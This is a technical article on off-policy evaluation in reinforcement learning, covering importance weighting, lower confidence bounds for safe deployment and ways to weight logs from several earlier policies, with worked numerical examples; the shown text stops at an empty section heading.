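# Lower confidence bounds on a policy's value from data logged by several earlier policies

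## What is being estimated, and from what data?

Off-policy evaluation estimates how well a decision rule would do, using only records that other decision rules produced. It belongs to statistics and to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions. People use it when trying out the new rule is costly or dangerous, such as when a clinic is considering a different treatment protocol or a website is about to change how it picks advertisements. The usual result is an estimate, but a more cautious version gives a lower confidence bound, a number computed from the records that lies at or below the new rule's true performance with a stated probability. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, set out this version for sequences of decisions and allowed the records to come from several earlier rules.

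### Policies, trajectories and values

A policy $\pi$ is a rule that gives the probability $\pi(a\mid s)$ of taking each action $a$ in each situation $s$. A rule that always takes the same action in a given situation is also a policy, with probabilities of 0 and 1, but its logs contain no data on the other actions in that situation.

A trajectory is one recorded run of a policy, a sequence of situations, actions and rewards:

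$$h=(s_1,a_1,r_1,\;s_2,a_2,r_2,\;\dots,\;s_T,a_T,r_T).$$

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes one example, HeartSteps, a mobile-health trial with 44 sedentary adults. At five decision times a day for 42 days, the system had a 0.6 probability of sending each available participant a suggestion to be active. The situation included recent step counts, location, temperature and time of day. The reward was the logarithm of the steps taken in the next 30 minutes. One participant's six weeks make a trajectory of up to 210 decisions.

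The return $G(h)$ is the total reward of one trajectory, sometimes with later rewards discounted to count for less. *Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Thomas, 2015), a doctoral thesis that works out much of the theory, rescales the return to lie between 0 and 1 by subtracting the smallest possible total and dividing by the difference between the largest and smallest possible totals. This requires known limits on the rewards, but it ensures that no return is negative, which is useful more than once.

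A policy's value is its expected return,

$$V(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\,[\,G(H)\mid H\sim\pi\,],$$

where $H\sim\pi$ means that running $\pi$ produced the trajectory $H$. It is an average, over the policy's own randomness and over everything the environment might do. If a return of 1 means success and 0 means failure, a policy with value 0.64 still fails 36 times in 100, and no statement about its value tells anyone which runs those will be.

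The simplest case is the contextual bandit, where the trajectory has length one. The policy takes a single action in a given situation, and a reward follows. Much of the research on logs from several policies is limited to this case because the calculations are short and the main difficulties already arise in it.

### Logs from several policies

A behaviour policy is a policy that somebody actually ran and that produced part of the logged data (the literature also speaks of a logging policy, or a logger). The evaluation policy, $\pi_e$, is the new one whose value is in question. The data set pairs every trajectory with the policy that produced it:

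$$D=\{(H_1,\pi_1),\,(H_2,\pi_2),\,\dots,\,(H_n,\pi_n)\}.$$

Many of the labels $\pi_i$ will be the same, since each behaviour policy usually contributes a large batch of trajectories. Some trajectories may come from the evaluation policy itself, for instance from a small pilot, but the hard and interesting case is when few or none do.

Such mixed logs are usual for any system that has been running for a while. Operators of online systems often replace their policies, as Agarwal, Basu and colleagues (2017) point out in *Effective Evaluation Using Logged Bandit Feedback from Multiple Loggers*, so their logs contain data from successive versions. Companies also run many A/B tests at the same time, each serving a different version to a random share of users. He, Xia and colleagues (2019) start from this situation in *Off-policy Learning for Multiple Loggers*. Mixed logs also arise when several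 sites pool their records, such as hospitals that treat the same disease under different protocols.

Kallus, Saito and Uehara (2020) point out in *Optimal Off-Policy Evaluation from Multiple Logging Policies* that the number of records from each policy is generally fixed by design, which statisticians call stratified sampling. The same estimator can have a different precision when a policy is instead picked at random for each record, even if the proportions come out the same.

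A useful log records the situation, the action, the reward and the probability with which the behaviour policy took that action. Agarwal and colleagues have the running system log this probability, and they also assume that anyone can later recompute the policy's probabilities for other actions. They consider this a very mild assumption because the operators designed the policies and can keep the code. That is reasonable for software, and in HeartSteps, too, the probability of 0.6 was part of the trial's design. But hospital records don't include the probability with which a doctor chose a treatment, so someone has to estimate it afterwards.

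### The importance weight

The logged returns come from the behaviour policies rather than the evaluation policy, so their average estimates the value of the mix of behaviour policies that collected the data. Weighting each trajectory by how much more or less often the evaluation policy would have produced it corrects for this.

Take a trajectory $h$ that behaviour policy $\pi_b$ produced. For any policy $\pi$, the probability of $h$ is a product of factors in order of time:

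$$\Pr(h\mid\pi)=p(s_1)\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\;p(r_t,s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t).$$

Here $p(s_1)$ is the probability of the first situation, and $p(r_t,s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$ is the probability of the reward and the next situation given what has just happened, with $s_{T+1}$ standing for the end of the run. These $p$ factors are the dynamics of the environment. Usually nobody knows them: they describe how patients respond to drugs, or whether a visitor comes back. But they do not depend on the policy. Divide the probability of $h$ under the evaluation policy by its probability under the behaviour policy, and every one of them appears once above the line and once below:

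$$w(h)=\frac{\Pr(h\mid\pi_e)}{\Pr(h\mid\pi_b)}=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi_e(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t\mid s_t)}.$$

This is the importance weight, a product of ratios of action probabilities. Computing it requires the two policies and the log, but not a model of the environment. The denominator is never zero, because a trajectory from $\pi_b$ contains only actions that have positive probability under $\pi_b$. The $p$ factors cancel even if the next situation depends on the whole history and not only on the latest step. Over a long trajectory, the product can become extremely large or extremely small.

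The weighted return $w(H)\,G(H)$ has the evaluation policy's value as its mean. Written out for a trajectory $H$ from $\pi_b$, with sums over possible trajectories, the proof takes two lines:

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,w(H)G(H)\mid H\sim\pi_b\,]=\sum_{h:\,\Pr(h\mid\pi_b)>0}\Pr(h\mid\pi_b)\,\frac{\Pr(h\mid\pi_e)}{\Pr(h\mid\pi_b)}\,G(h)$$

$$=\sum_{h}\Pr(h\mid\pi_e)\,G(h)=V(\pi_e).$$

The first line is the definition of an expectation. In the second, $\Pr(h\mid\pi_b)$ cancels and the sum is extended to all trajectories, which requires a condition. Under that condition, each weighted return is an unbiased estimate of $V(\pi_e)$, whichever behaviour policy it came from, and so is the average over the whole data set. Dividing by the trajectory's probability under the policy that produced it, as here, is called own-policy weighting. An alternative, mixture weighting, divides by the average probability over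 all the behaviour policies.

### Coverage, and what else the proof assumes

The coverage condition requires that anything the evaluation policy might do had some chance of appearing in the logs. Extending the sum introduces no error only if the added trajectories, which $\pi_b$ could never produce, also have probability zero under $\pi_e$. Thomas states this condition for individual actions. If $\pi_e$ gives an action positive probability in some situation, every behaviour policy must also give it positive probability there.

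Kallus and colleagues distinguish between two coverage requirements. Own-policy weighting requires every behaviour policy to cover the evaluation policy on its own. Mixture weighting has a weaker requirement. In the one-step case, each action the evaluation policy might take must be possible under at least one behaviour policy. For longer trajectories, covering the actions at each step separately is not enough. Suppose one behaviour policy always takes action A and another always takes B. Together they cover both actions at every step, but neither can produce the sequence A, B, so their logs contain no trajectory that shows what happens after it.

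Without coverage, some trajectories are missing from the sum, and the mean of the weighted return falls short of $V(\pi_e)$ by exactly their contribution. Rescaled returns are never negative, so that contribution cannot be negative either, and Thomas proves that the expected value of the estimate never exceeds the true value, whatever the policies cover. A gap in coverage therefore makes a lower bound looser but does not make it false. This no longer holds if returns can be negative, because the missing trajectories might be precisely those with large negative returns.

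Operators can ensure coverage in advance by giving every action some minimum probability whenever they deploy a policy, as Agarwal and colleagues suggest. A tiny minimum is enough for the proof, but Rawat notes that stable estimation needs action probabilities well above zero.

The estimate also relies on the recorded situation including every factor that affected both the action and the outcome. In Rawat's example, counsellors decide how often to visit a family. Their decision may depend on the family's recorded history, but not on an unrecorded risk that also predicts how the child will fare. The assumption holds automatically when software draws its actions at random with logged probabilities. When people chose the actions, whether it holds is a matter of judgement, and a violation can make the estimate too high or too low.

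The other assumption is that the environment stays the same, both across the logs and after deployment. The $p$ factors cancelled because they were the same in the numerator and denominator. Thomas gives two examples where they would differ: a robot that has worn down since the data was collected, and bacteria that have since become resistant to a treatment, so that old records make the treatment look better than it now is. The environment can also differ between sites whose data is pooled. If the hospitals' patients differ, own-policy weighting still estimates the evaluation policy's value averaged over the hospitals in proportion to their records, but a particular hospital may need a different number. More data from the old conditions does not fix these problems, and the confidence level does not account for them.

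### What a lower confidence bound claims

A lower confidence bound is a number $L(D)$, computed from the data, such that

$$\Pr\big(L(D)\le V(\pi_e)\big)\ge 1-\delta .$$

Delta ($\delta$) is the accepted probability that the bound lies above the true value. A bound with $\delta=0.05$ is a 95% lower bound.

In this formula, the data are random, while the value $V(\pi_e)$ is fixed but unknown. Brunskill (2019) lists the historical data as a random variable in *Lecture 15*, a set of slides for a Stanford course on reinforcement learning. The probability therefore refers to the collection of the logs. If we repeatedly ran the same behaviour policies in the same environment, collected the same number of records from each, and computed $L$ afresh every time, $L$ would be at or below $V(\pi_e)$ in at least 95% of the repetitions.

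In practice the data are collected only once. If the real logs give $L=0.58$, the user can say that this figure came from a procedure whose bound exceeds the true value at most 5% of the time. To say that, given these logs, the value is at least 0.58 with probability 95%, the user would need a prior distribution over possible values, which the argument so far has not used. The guarantee also requires that the evaluation policy was chosen before anyone looked at $D$. It no longer holds if someone uses the same logs to pick the best-looking of fifty candidates and then quotes that candidate's 95% bound.

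Thomas and colleagues also run the calculation in reverse. The user supplies a number, such as a minimum acceptable value, and the method returns the confidence with which that number is a lower bound. If the true value is below that number, the method will return a confidence of 95% or more in at most 5% of repetitions.

When returns lie between 0 and 1, the constant $L=0$ is a valid lower bound for every policy and every delta, but it is useless because the value is already known to be at least 0. A method is better the closer its bound gets to $V(\pi_e)$ while remaining valid.

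### A running example

The smallest case that shows the difficulties has one situation, one choice between actions A and B, and a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. Agarwal and colleagues use a similar toy problem, in which the new policy resembles one of the two earlier policies and differs sharply from the other.

| | Action A | Action B | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of success | 0.4 | 0.7 | |
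| Policy 1 (500 records) | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.43 |
| Policy 2 (500 records) | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.67 |
| Evaluation policy (no records) | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.64 |

The evaluation policy's value is $0.2\times0.4+0.8\times0.7=0.64$. The safety threshold, the value a policy must be shown to reach before anyone may deploy it, is 0.55, and delta is 0.05. The evaluation policy is thus slightly worse than policy 2 and safe by a margin of 0.09. The person holding the logs doesn't know this. They have the action probabilities and 1,000 records, each showing an action and whether it succeeded, but not the true success probabilities, 0.4 and 0.7.

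The raw success rate of the pooled records does not estimate the evaluation policy's value. Its expected value is 0.55, the plain average of 0.43 and 0.67, whatever the evaluation policy is. It equals the threshold only by coincidence.

With own-policy weighting, a record from policy 1 gets weight $0.2/0.9\approx0.22$ if the action was A and $0.8/0.1=8$ if it was B. For policy 2 the weights are $0.2/0.1=2$ and $0.8/0.9\approx0.89$. Both policies cover both actions, so the mean of the weighted return should be 0.64 in either batch, and it is. For policy 1 the sum is

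$$0.9\times\tfrac{0.2}{0.9}\times0.4\;+\;0.1\times8\times0.7\;=\;0.08+0.56\;=\;0.64,$$

and for policy 2 the same 0.08 and 0.56 appear by way of different weights. Yet no single record from policy 1 is anywhere near 0.64. Each one contributes 0, or 0.22, or 8, and the eights, which supply 0.56 of the 0.64, come from about 35 of the 500 records. A bound that is to clear this policy for deployment, and be right about it, has to land between 0.55 and 0.64.

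## Why does a safety constraint call for a lower bound and not a best estimate?

The safety threshold $\tau$ is 0.55 in the running example. The operator does not know the evaluation policy's value and has to decide using a number computed from the logs. The average weighted return is unbiased, so its errors would cancel out over many repetitions, but the average from the one set of logs at hand may well be too high.

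### The deployment rule

With a lower confidence bound, the rule is to deploy the evaluation policy only if $L(D)\ge\tau$, and otherwise to keep the current policy. To see what this guarantees, take a fixed policy that is unsafe, so that $V(\pi_e)<\tau$. The operator approves it only if $L(D)\ge\tau$, and then $L(D)$ also lies above $V(\pi_e)$. By definition, a lower confidence bound does that with probability at most delta. So for every unsafe policy,

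$$\Pr\big(L(D)\ge\tau\big)\;\le\;\Pr\big(L(D)>V(\pi_e)\big)\;\le\;\delta .$$

The proof works for any valid bound, any number of behaviour policies, and any unsafe policy, however close to the threshold. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) uses this guarantee to define safety. A learning algorithm is safe if the probability that it returns a policy with value below a baseline is at most delta, where the user chooses both the baseline and delta.

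Suppose the operator approves a policy whenever the best estimate of its value reaches the threshold $\tau$. If the estimate is about as likely to fall above the true value as below it, a policy whose value is just below $\tau$ passes about half the time. More data narrows the range of values for which this happens, but a policy close enough to the threshold still has about an even chance of passing.

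In the running example, own-policy weighting gives the estimate a standard error of about 0.047. Round this to 0.05 and treat the estimate as normally distributed. A 95% lower bound is then the estimate minus $1.645\times0.05\approx0.082$, so the estimate has to reach 0.632 before the operator approves. (The normal approximation keeps the arithmetic short here; there are more careful ways to compute a bound.)

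| True value of the policy | Approved if the estimate reaches 0.55 | Approved if the 95% lower bound reaches 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (unsafe) | 16% | 0.4% |
| 0.54 (unsafe) | 42% | 3% |
| 0.64 (safe, the running example) | 96% | 56% |
| 0.70 (safe) | 99.9% | 91% |

Delta limits how often unsafe policies pass, but not the share of approved policies that are unsafe, which also depends on what people propose. Suppose a company tests 100 new policies, each on fresh logs. Ninety have values just below 0.55 and ten have a value of 0.64. About 4.5 of the ninety and 5.6 of the ten pass, so nearly half of the deployed policies are unsafe even though every bound was valid. With $\delta=0.01$, about 0.9 and 3.0 pass, and the unsafe share falls to under a quarter.

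### Choosing among many candidates

The proof assumed a fixed policy. Usually a team has many candidates and wants to deploy whichever looks best, and this makes the best estimate much less reliable. Take twenty candidates, all with a true value of 0.50, and give each an independent, normally distributed estimate with standard error 0.05. None of them is safe. The largest of twenty standard normal draws averages about 1.87, so

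$$\mathbb{E}[\text{best estimate}]\approx0.50+1.87\times0.05\approx0.59,$$

$$\Pr(\text{at least one estimate}\ge0.55)=1-0.841^{20}\approx0.97 .$$

Each estimate is unbiased, but the largest is too high by 0.09 on average, because choosing the largest estimate mostly selects for a large positive error. Choosing this way also favours policies that the logs cover poorly. If one of these policies takes actions that the behaviour policies rarely took, its weights are more extreme and its standard error might be 0.15. Its chance of looking safe is then 37% instead of 16%, though it is no better than the others. Judging each policy by its lower bound, which is called pessimism, corrects for this by subtracting more from uncertain estimates.

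Computing a separate 95% bound for each candidate still does not keep the overall error rate within the 5% the operator accepted. In this example, at least one of the twenty bounds reaches the threshold about 8% of the time. If all twenty values lay just below 0.55, this would happen 64% of the time. Thomas and colleagues point out that testing even two policies on the same data can raise the error rate to as much as $2\delta$.

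The remedy is to divide delta by the number of candidates. With $k$ candidates $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_k$, compute each bound $L_j$ with error probability $\delta/k$. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, so

$$\Pr\big(L_j(D)>V(\pi_j)\text{ for some }j\big)\;\le\;\sum_{j=1}^{k}\frac{\delta}{k}=\delta .$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$, all the bounds hold at once. When they do, every candidate whose bound reaches the threshold is safe, and the operator can pick any of them for any reason, including that it has the highest estimated value. This is true even if the estimates are not independent, which is useful because operators normally test all candidates on the same logs.

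For twenty candidates, $\delta/k=0.0025$, and the amount to subtract from each estimate rises from 0.082 to 0.140. If one of the twenty had a value of 0.64, its chance of approval would drop from 56% to 16%. Each further candidate adds less to this amount, which reaches 0.195 for a thousand candidates. But the team has to fix the list before looking at the data and count every policy it tries, including those it discards. A training algorithm that searches a continuous range of policies has no such list, so Thomas and colleagues keep part of the data out of the search and use it to test a single candidate.

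### Limits on cost

Many safety constraints limit a cost, which calls for an upper bound. A clinic might require that patients spend at most one hour a day on average with low blood sugar. Let $C(h)$ be the cost of a trajectory, $C_{\max}$ the largest possible cost and $c$ the limit. Define the return as

$$G(h)=C_{\max}-C(h).$$

The policy's value is then $C_{\max}$ minus its expected cost, so the expected cost is at most $c$ exactly when the value is at least the threshold $C_{\max}-c$. Dividing both the return and the threshold by $C_{\max}$ puts the return between 0 and 1. For the clinic, $C_{\max}=24$ hours and the threshold becomes $23/24\approx0.958$. A lower bound of 0.97 would show, at the stated confidence, that patients average at most $24\times0.03=0.72$ hours.

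Averaging the weighted costs is dangerous if coverage is incomplete. Suppose that on 10% of days the new policy gives a dose that no behaviour policy ever gave. Such days are missing from the logs and add nothing to the average weighted cost, which in effect counts them as days without low blood sugar. After costs are converted to returns, the missing days add nothing to the average return instead, so each counts as 24 hours of low blood sugar and the bound stays valid.

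An operator may want both a minimum value and a limit on cost. Testing a single fixed policy against both constraints does not require dividing delta between them. If the policy breaks one constraint, the operator approves it only if the bound for that constraint is wrong, which happens with probability at most delta. Testing many policies is different because an error on any one of them can lead to an unsafe deployment.

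### Averages and rare disasters

A bound on the mean gives little information about rare events. When returns lie between 0 and 1, an event with probability 0.01 can change the mean by at most 0.01. For example, suppose one policy always returns 0.65, while another returns 0.67 in 99 runs out of 100 and 0 in the remaining one, because the patient dies. The second policy has the higher mean, about 0.663, so it would rank higher even if each policy's bound equalled its true mean.

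The remedy is to change the score to 1 if a trajectory avoided the harm and 0 if the harm occurred. The policy's value is then the probability that a trajectory avoids the harm, and the same deployment rule applies with a threshold of, say, 0.99. The user only needs to recognise the harm in a trajectory, not know what causes it.

Strict thresholds of this kind require a lot of data. Even if every record comes from the evaluation policy itself and none shows harm, a 95% lower bound of 0.99 takes about 300 runs, and one of 0.999 takes about 3,000. Records from other policies are less informative. If none of the 1,000 records in the running example showed harm, the average weighted score would equal the average weight, which has mean 1 and a standard error of about 0.05. The lower bound would then typically be about 0.91, compared with 0.997 from 1,000 harmless runs of the evaluation policy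 itself.

Other methods bound how much the returns vary. Importance weights correct the mean of the returns but not their variance. *High-Confidence Off-Policy (or Counterfactual) Variance Estimation* (Chandak, Shankar and Thomas, 2021) shows this with a counterexample. The evaluation policy always takes an action that gives a reward of 1, so its returns have no variance. The behaviour policy takes that action half the time, so the weighted returns are 2 or 0 and have variance 1. In the running example, the weighted returns from policy 1 have a variance of about 4.1, while the evaluation policy's own returns have a variance of 0.23.

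The solution uses the identity that the variance is the mean of $G^2$ minus the square of the mean of $G$. Importance weighting can estimate both means, so subtracting a lower bound on the second term from an upper bound on the first gives an upper bound on the variance. In 100 trials each on simulations of a diabetes treatment, a recommender system and a small grid world, bounds based on concentration inequalities (which hold for any distribution within known limits) were valid but often loose. Bounds from resampling the data were tighter, but their error rate can exceed delta. Limiting variance is also an indirect way to prevent disasters, because unusually good runs increase the variance too.

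*Universal Off-Policy Evaluation* (Chandak, Niekum and colleagues, 2021) bounds the whole distribution of returns. Let $F(\nu)$ be the probability that the evaluation policy's return is at most $\nu$. Weighting the records whose return is at most $\nu$ gives an unbiased estimate of $F(\nu)$, even when the records come from several behaviour policies. The method computes upper and lower bounds on $F$ at several chosen levels of $\nu$ and divides $\delta$ among them. Because $F$ never decreases as $\nu$ rises, these bounds also limit $F$ between those levels, which gives a band that contains all of $F$ with probability at least $1-\delta$.

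To bound any feature of the returns, the user looks for the worst distribution that fits inside the band. This works for the mean, the median, the variance and the conditional value at risk (the average return over the worst runs, such as the worst 5%). All these bounds hold at the same time, so using several needs no further correction. In simulations, the bounds on the mean were close to those from a method designed for the mean alone, and the bounds on the variance often needed only a tenth as much data as specialised variance bounds. Bounds on the variance and the conditional value at risk still needed more data than bounds on the median, because they depend on rare returns. *Distributional Off-Policy Evaluation with Deep Quantile Process Regression* (2026) presents a way to estimate the whole return distribution with neural networks, using no more samples than conventional methods need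 to estimate a single value. An operator would still need a confidence bound on such an estimate before using it in the deployment rule.

### The price of caution

The main objection to pessimism is that it rejects good policies when there is little data. In the running example, the operator turns down a safe policy 44% of the time. If the current policy is doing harm, each such rejection prolongs the harm. Bounds can also be more cautious in practice than delta requires. When Thomas and colleagues tested their algorithms on a simulated car that has to climb out of a valley, the algorithms wrongly declared policies safe less than 0.6% of the time, although delta allowed 5%.

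This is a good argument against using a very small $\delta$ everywhere, but not against using a bound. If the best estimate's error is symmetric around zero, the estimate is a lower bound with $\delta=0.5$, since it lies above the true value half the time. So the operator is choosing a $\delta$ either way, and the right choice depends on how bad each kind of error is.

Suppose a candidate is equally likely to have a value of 0.50 or 0.64. Deploying the bad policy costs $K$ times as much as missing the good one. Using the probabilities from the table, the expected cost is

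$$\tfrac12(0.159K+0.036)\ \text{with the estimate},\qquad \tfrac12(0.004K+0.438)\ \text{with the 95\% bound}.$$

The two are equal at $K\approx2.6$. If a bad deployment is about as bad as a missed improvement, as it might be for the layout of a web page, the operator should use the estimate. If it is ten times as bad, the 95% bound is much better, and if it is a hundred times as bad, $\delta=0.01$ is better still. The calculation also has to include what happens after a rejection, because the operator can often collect more data and test the policy again, whereas a serious injury cannot be undone.

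Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of guarantees that hold with a stated probability, advises practitioners to wait for more data rather than deploy when coverage is poor. That makes sense when the current policy is acceptable. With enough data, a lower bound can also justify deploying a policy that is only modestly better. Thomas gives an example from digital marketing with 100,000 trajectories, where users clicked 0.432% of the time under the current policy. The 95% lower bound for the new policy was 0.447%, high enough to approve it, while the best estimate was 0.484% and the true rate was about 0.496%.

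### The Seldonian framework

Thomas, da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, extend the deployment rule to machine learning in general. They treat a learning algorithm as a function $a$ that takes the data $D$ and returns a solution $a(D)$, such as a policy or a classifier. The user supplies a measure of undesirable behaviour, $g$, which is positive when a solution is unacceptable, and a delta. The algorithm is Seldonian if it satisfies

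$$\Pr\big(g(a(D))\le0\big)\ge1-\delta .$$

Setting $g(\pi)=\tau-V(\pi)$ gives the safety threshold used here. A user can also impose several constraints, each with its own $\delta$.

An algorithm of this kind must be able to return "no solution found", either because no acceptable solution exists or because there is not enough data to confirm one. According to the University of Massachusetts' *AI Safety* page, an algorithm that had to be certain of never causing harm would be unable to act. The framework makes the algorithm's designer responsible for satisfying the constraint, so that a doctor, for example, can use the algorithm without expertise in statistics. But the framework covers only behaviour that the user has thought of and defined as undesirable.

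Thomas and colleagues used a detailed simulator of human metabolism to adjust the insulin doses that a person with type 1 diabetes injects before meals. Each trajectory was one day, and all the data came from a single initial policy. The constraint was that a new policy must not increase the prevalence of low blood sugar, with especially large penalties for dangerously low levels. For comparison, they ran a very similar algorithm without the constraint, which used importance weighting to estimate how well each policy would do and returned the one with the best estimate. That algorithm's reward function also penalised low blood sugar.

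The comparison algorithm nevertheless often proposed policies that made low blood sugar more common. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials, and it could improve on the initial policy with one to five months of data. Zero failures in 200 trials is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 1.5%. The supplement calls the algorithm quasi-Seldonian, the term for methods that rely on reasonable but false assumptions, such as that an average is exactly normally distributed. Its guarantee is therefore approximate. Neither algorithm was meant for direct use on patients.

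## How should records from different policies be weighted?

When several behaviour policies contributed to the log, unlike in the insulin simulations, the operator must decide how much weight to give each policy's records. In the running example, this choice alone changes the variance of the estimate almost sixfold.

### The weighting formulas

Suppose behaviour policies $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_K$, all with known action probabilities, contributed $n_1,\dots,n_K$ records, $n$ in total. Let $P_k(h)$ be the probability of trajectory $h$ under $\pi_k$, and $P_e(h)$ its probability under the evaluation policy $\pi_e$. In the one-step case, $P_e(h)/P_k(h)$ is $\pi_e(a\mid s)/\pi_k(a\mid s)$.

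Own-policy weighting averages the weighted returns over all the records:

$$\hat V_{\text{own}}=\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{i=1}^{n_k}\frac{P_e(H_{ki})}{P_k(H_{ki})}\,G(H_{ki}).$$

This amounts to computing a separate estimate $\hat V_k$ from each policy's batch and averaging them in proportion to the batch sizes. Inverse-variance weighting keeps the separate estimates but lets the precise ones count for more:

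$$\hat V_{\text{inv}}=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\lambda_k\hat V_k,\qquad \lambda_k=\frac{n_k/\sigma_k^2}{\sum_j n_j/\sigma_j^2}.$$

Here $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance of a single weighted return from policy $k$, so $\hat V_k$ has variance $\sigma_k^2/n_k$. No other fixed batch weights that sum to 1 give the combined estimate a lower variance.

Mixture weighting divides every record by the same average probability, whichever policy produced it:

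$$\hat V_{\text{mix}}=\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{i=1}^{n_k}\frac{P_e(H_{ki})}{P_{\text{avg}}(H_{ki})}\,G(H_{ki}),\qquad P_{\text{avg}}(h)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{n_k}{n}P_k(h).$$

Mixture weighting comes from computer graphics. Rendering an image requires difficult integrals, and Veach and Guibas (1995), in *Optimally Combining Sampling Techniques for Monte Carlo Rendering*, estimated them with samples from several distributions, each suited to a different difficult part of the integral. To combine the samples, one gives distribution $k$ a share $\beta_k(h)$ of the responsibility for each outcome $h$, with the shares for each outcome adding up to 1, and multiplies the ordinary importance weight by $n\beta_k(h)/n_k$. Own-policy weighting uses the share $n_k/n$ and inverse-variance weighting uses $\lambda_k$, both the same for every outcome. Mixture weighting uses

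$$\beta_k(h)=\frac{n_kP_k(h)}{\sum_j n_jP_j(h)},$$

which is the fraction of all copies of $h$ in the log that one would expect to come from policy $k$. Its usual name in statistics is the balance heuristic. Agarwal and colleagues brought it to contextual bandits, where they also introduced inverse-variance weighting.

### Unbiasedness with pooled coverage

To find the mean of the mixture estimate, sum over all trajectories that at least one behaviour policy could produce:

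$$\mathbb{E}[\hat V_{\text{mix}}]=\frac1n\sum_{k}n_k\sum_h P_k(h)\frac{P_e(h)}{P_{\text{avg}}(h)}G(h)$$

$$=\sum_h\frac{\sum_k (n_k/n)P_k(h)}{P_{\text{avg}}(h)}\,P_e(h)\,G(h)=\sum_hP_e(h)\,G(h)=V(\pi_e).$$

The fraction in the second line is 1 by the definition of $P_{\text{avg}}$. The last step is valid as long as $P_{\text{avg}}(h)$ is positive wherever $P_e(h)G(h)$ is nonzero. The logging policies therefore only have to cover the evaluation policy together, and Agarwal and colleagues note that the policies need not cover actions whose reward is zero.

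Suppose policy 1 in the running example always took A and policy 2 always took B. Own-policy weighting would give A a weight of 0.2 and B a weight of 0.8. The two batches would average $0.2\times0.4=0.08$ and $0.8\times0.7=0.56$, so the overall estimate would average 0.32, half the true value. Mixture weighting divides by 0.5 instead of 1, which doubles both weights and gives the correct average of 0.64.

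With mixture weighting, however, each batch alone no longer estimates the value. With the original policies, the weighted rewards average 0.256 in policy 1's batch and 1.024 in policy 2's, and only the average of the two equals the value, 0.64. Mixture weighting can therefore be biased when the environment differs between batches. Suppose each policy ran in a different hospital, and B succeeds 50% of the time in policy 1's hospital but 70% of the time in policy 2's. The evaluation policy's value, averaged over the two hospitals, is 0.56. Own-policy weighting estimates this correctly, but mixture weighting gives 0.624 on average. Hospitals with different patients should therefore not pool their logs this way unless the recorded situation captures the difference.

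### Variances in the running example

With own-policy weighting, a weighted reward has a variance of 4.09 if the record came from policy 1 and 0.25 if it came from policy 2. The estimate's variance is the average of these two variances, divided by $n$, or $2.17/n$. Nearly all of it comes from the weights of 8 in policy 1's batch. The operator could reduce the variance to $0.50/n$ by discarding that batch, even though only half the data would remain.

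Inverse-variance weighting does almost the same thing. It gives policy 1's estimate a weight of 0.06 and policy 2's estimate 0.94, for a variance of $0.47/n$.

Mixture weighting makes better use of policy 1's records. The average policy takes each action with probability 0.5, so the weight is 0.4 for A and 1.6 for B. The weights of 8 disappear because policy 2 supplies plenty of B records, so the few from policy 1 no longer have to represent all the B's that the evaluation policy would take. The weighted rewards have a variance of 0.17 in policy 1's batch and 0.57 in policy 2's, for an average of 0.37.

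| Method | Variance | Standard error for $n=1{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|
| Own-policy weighting | $2.17/n$ | 0.047 |
| Policy 2's 500 records alone | $0.50/n$ | 0.022 |
| Inverse-variance weighting | $0.47/n$ | 0.022 |
| Mixture weighting | $0.37/n$ | 0.019 |
| 1,000 new runs of the evaluation policy | $0.23/n$ | 0.015 |

Under the normal approximation, the smaller standard error puts the 95% lower bound at the estimate minus 0.032 and raises the deployment rule's probability of approving this safe policy from 56% to more than 99%.

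These figures assume fixed batch sizes. If a coin toss had picked the policy for each record, the variance of mixture weighting would be $0.52/n$, because the number of records from each policy would vary too.

Agarwal and colleagues prove that mixture weighting never has a higher variance than own-policy weighting when every behaviour policy covers the evaluation policy. One way to see this is to write each variance, multiplied by $n$, as a mean square minus a squared mean. The mean squares satisfy

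$$\sum_h\frac{P_e(h)^2G(h)^2}{P_{\text{avg}}(h)}\;\le\;\sum_k\frac{n_k}{n}\sum_h\frac{P_e(h)^2G(h)^2}{P_k(h)},$$

because the reciprocal of an average is at most the average of the reciprocals. (To keep the notation short, this treats the return as fixed by the trajectory, which contains all the rewards.) Own-policy weighting then subtracts $V(\pi_e)^2$. Mixture weighting subtracts the average of the squared batch means, which is at least as large because the batch means average to $V(\pi_e)$. Mixture weighting thus starts from a smaller number and subtracts a larger one. In the example, it has $0.93-0.56=0.37$ and own-policy weighting has $2.58-0.41=2.17$.

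### When inverse-variance weighting is better

Now let the evaluation policy be identical to policy 2 and every reward be 1. Every weighted reward from policy 2 is then 1, so inverse-variance weighting uses only that batch and has variance 0. Mixture weighting gives A a weight of 0.2 and B a weight of 1.8. Its estimate is the average of these weights over the records, which depends on how often each action was logged, so its variance is $0.23/n$.

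The reversal also happens in less extreme cases. In Agarwal and colleagues' toy problem, the better action in each situation earns 10 and the other earns 1, and the log holds one record from each of two policies. Own-policy weighting has a variance of 64.27, which falls to 4.27 if the operator discards the record from the policy that differs more from the evaluation policy. By the formulas above, the variance is about 12.4 for mixture weighting and 4.2 for inverse-variance weighting, so mixture weighting would also do better without that record.

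Which scheme has the lower variance therefore depends on the rewards, which the operator does not know in advance, a problem Kallus and colleagues call a dilemma.

Another problem with inverse-variance weighting is that the operator has to estimate the unknown variances $\sigma_k^2$. Suppose policy 1 had contributed only 20 records. With probability 23%, none of them would be a successful B. The batch would then contain only weighted rewards of 0 and 0.22, averaging about 0.09, and its estimated variance would be very small. It would typically get a weight of 0.46 when combined with 500 records from policy 2, pulling the estimate down to about 0.39. Estimating the variances from separate records removes the resulting bias, although the weights can still be poor. Kallus and colleagues show that as the data grow, estimated variances eventually give the same precision as known ones.

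### Subtracting predicted rewards

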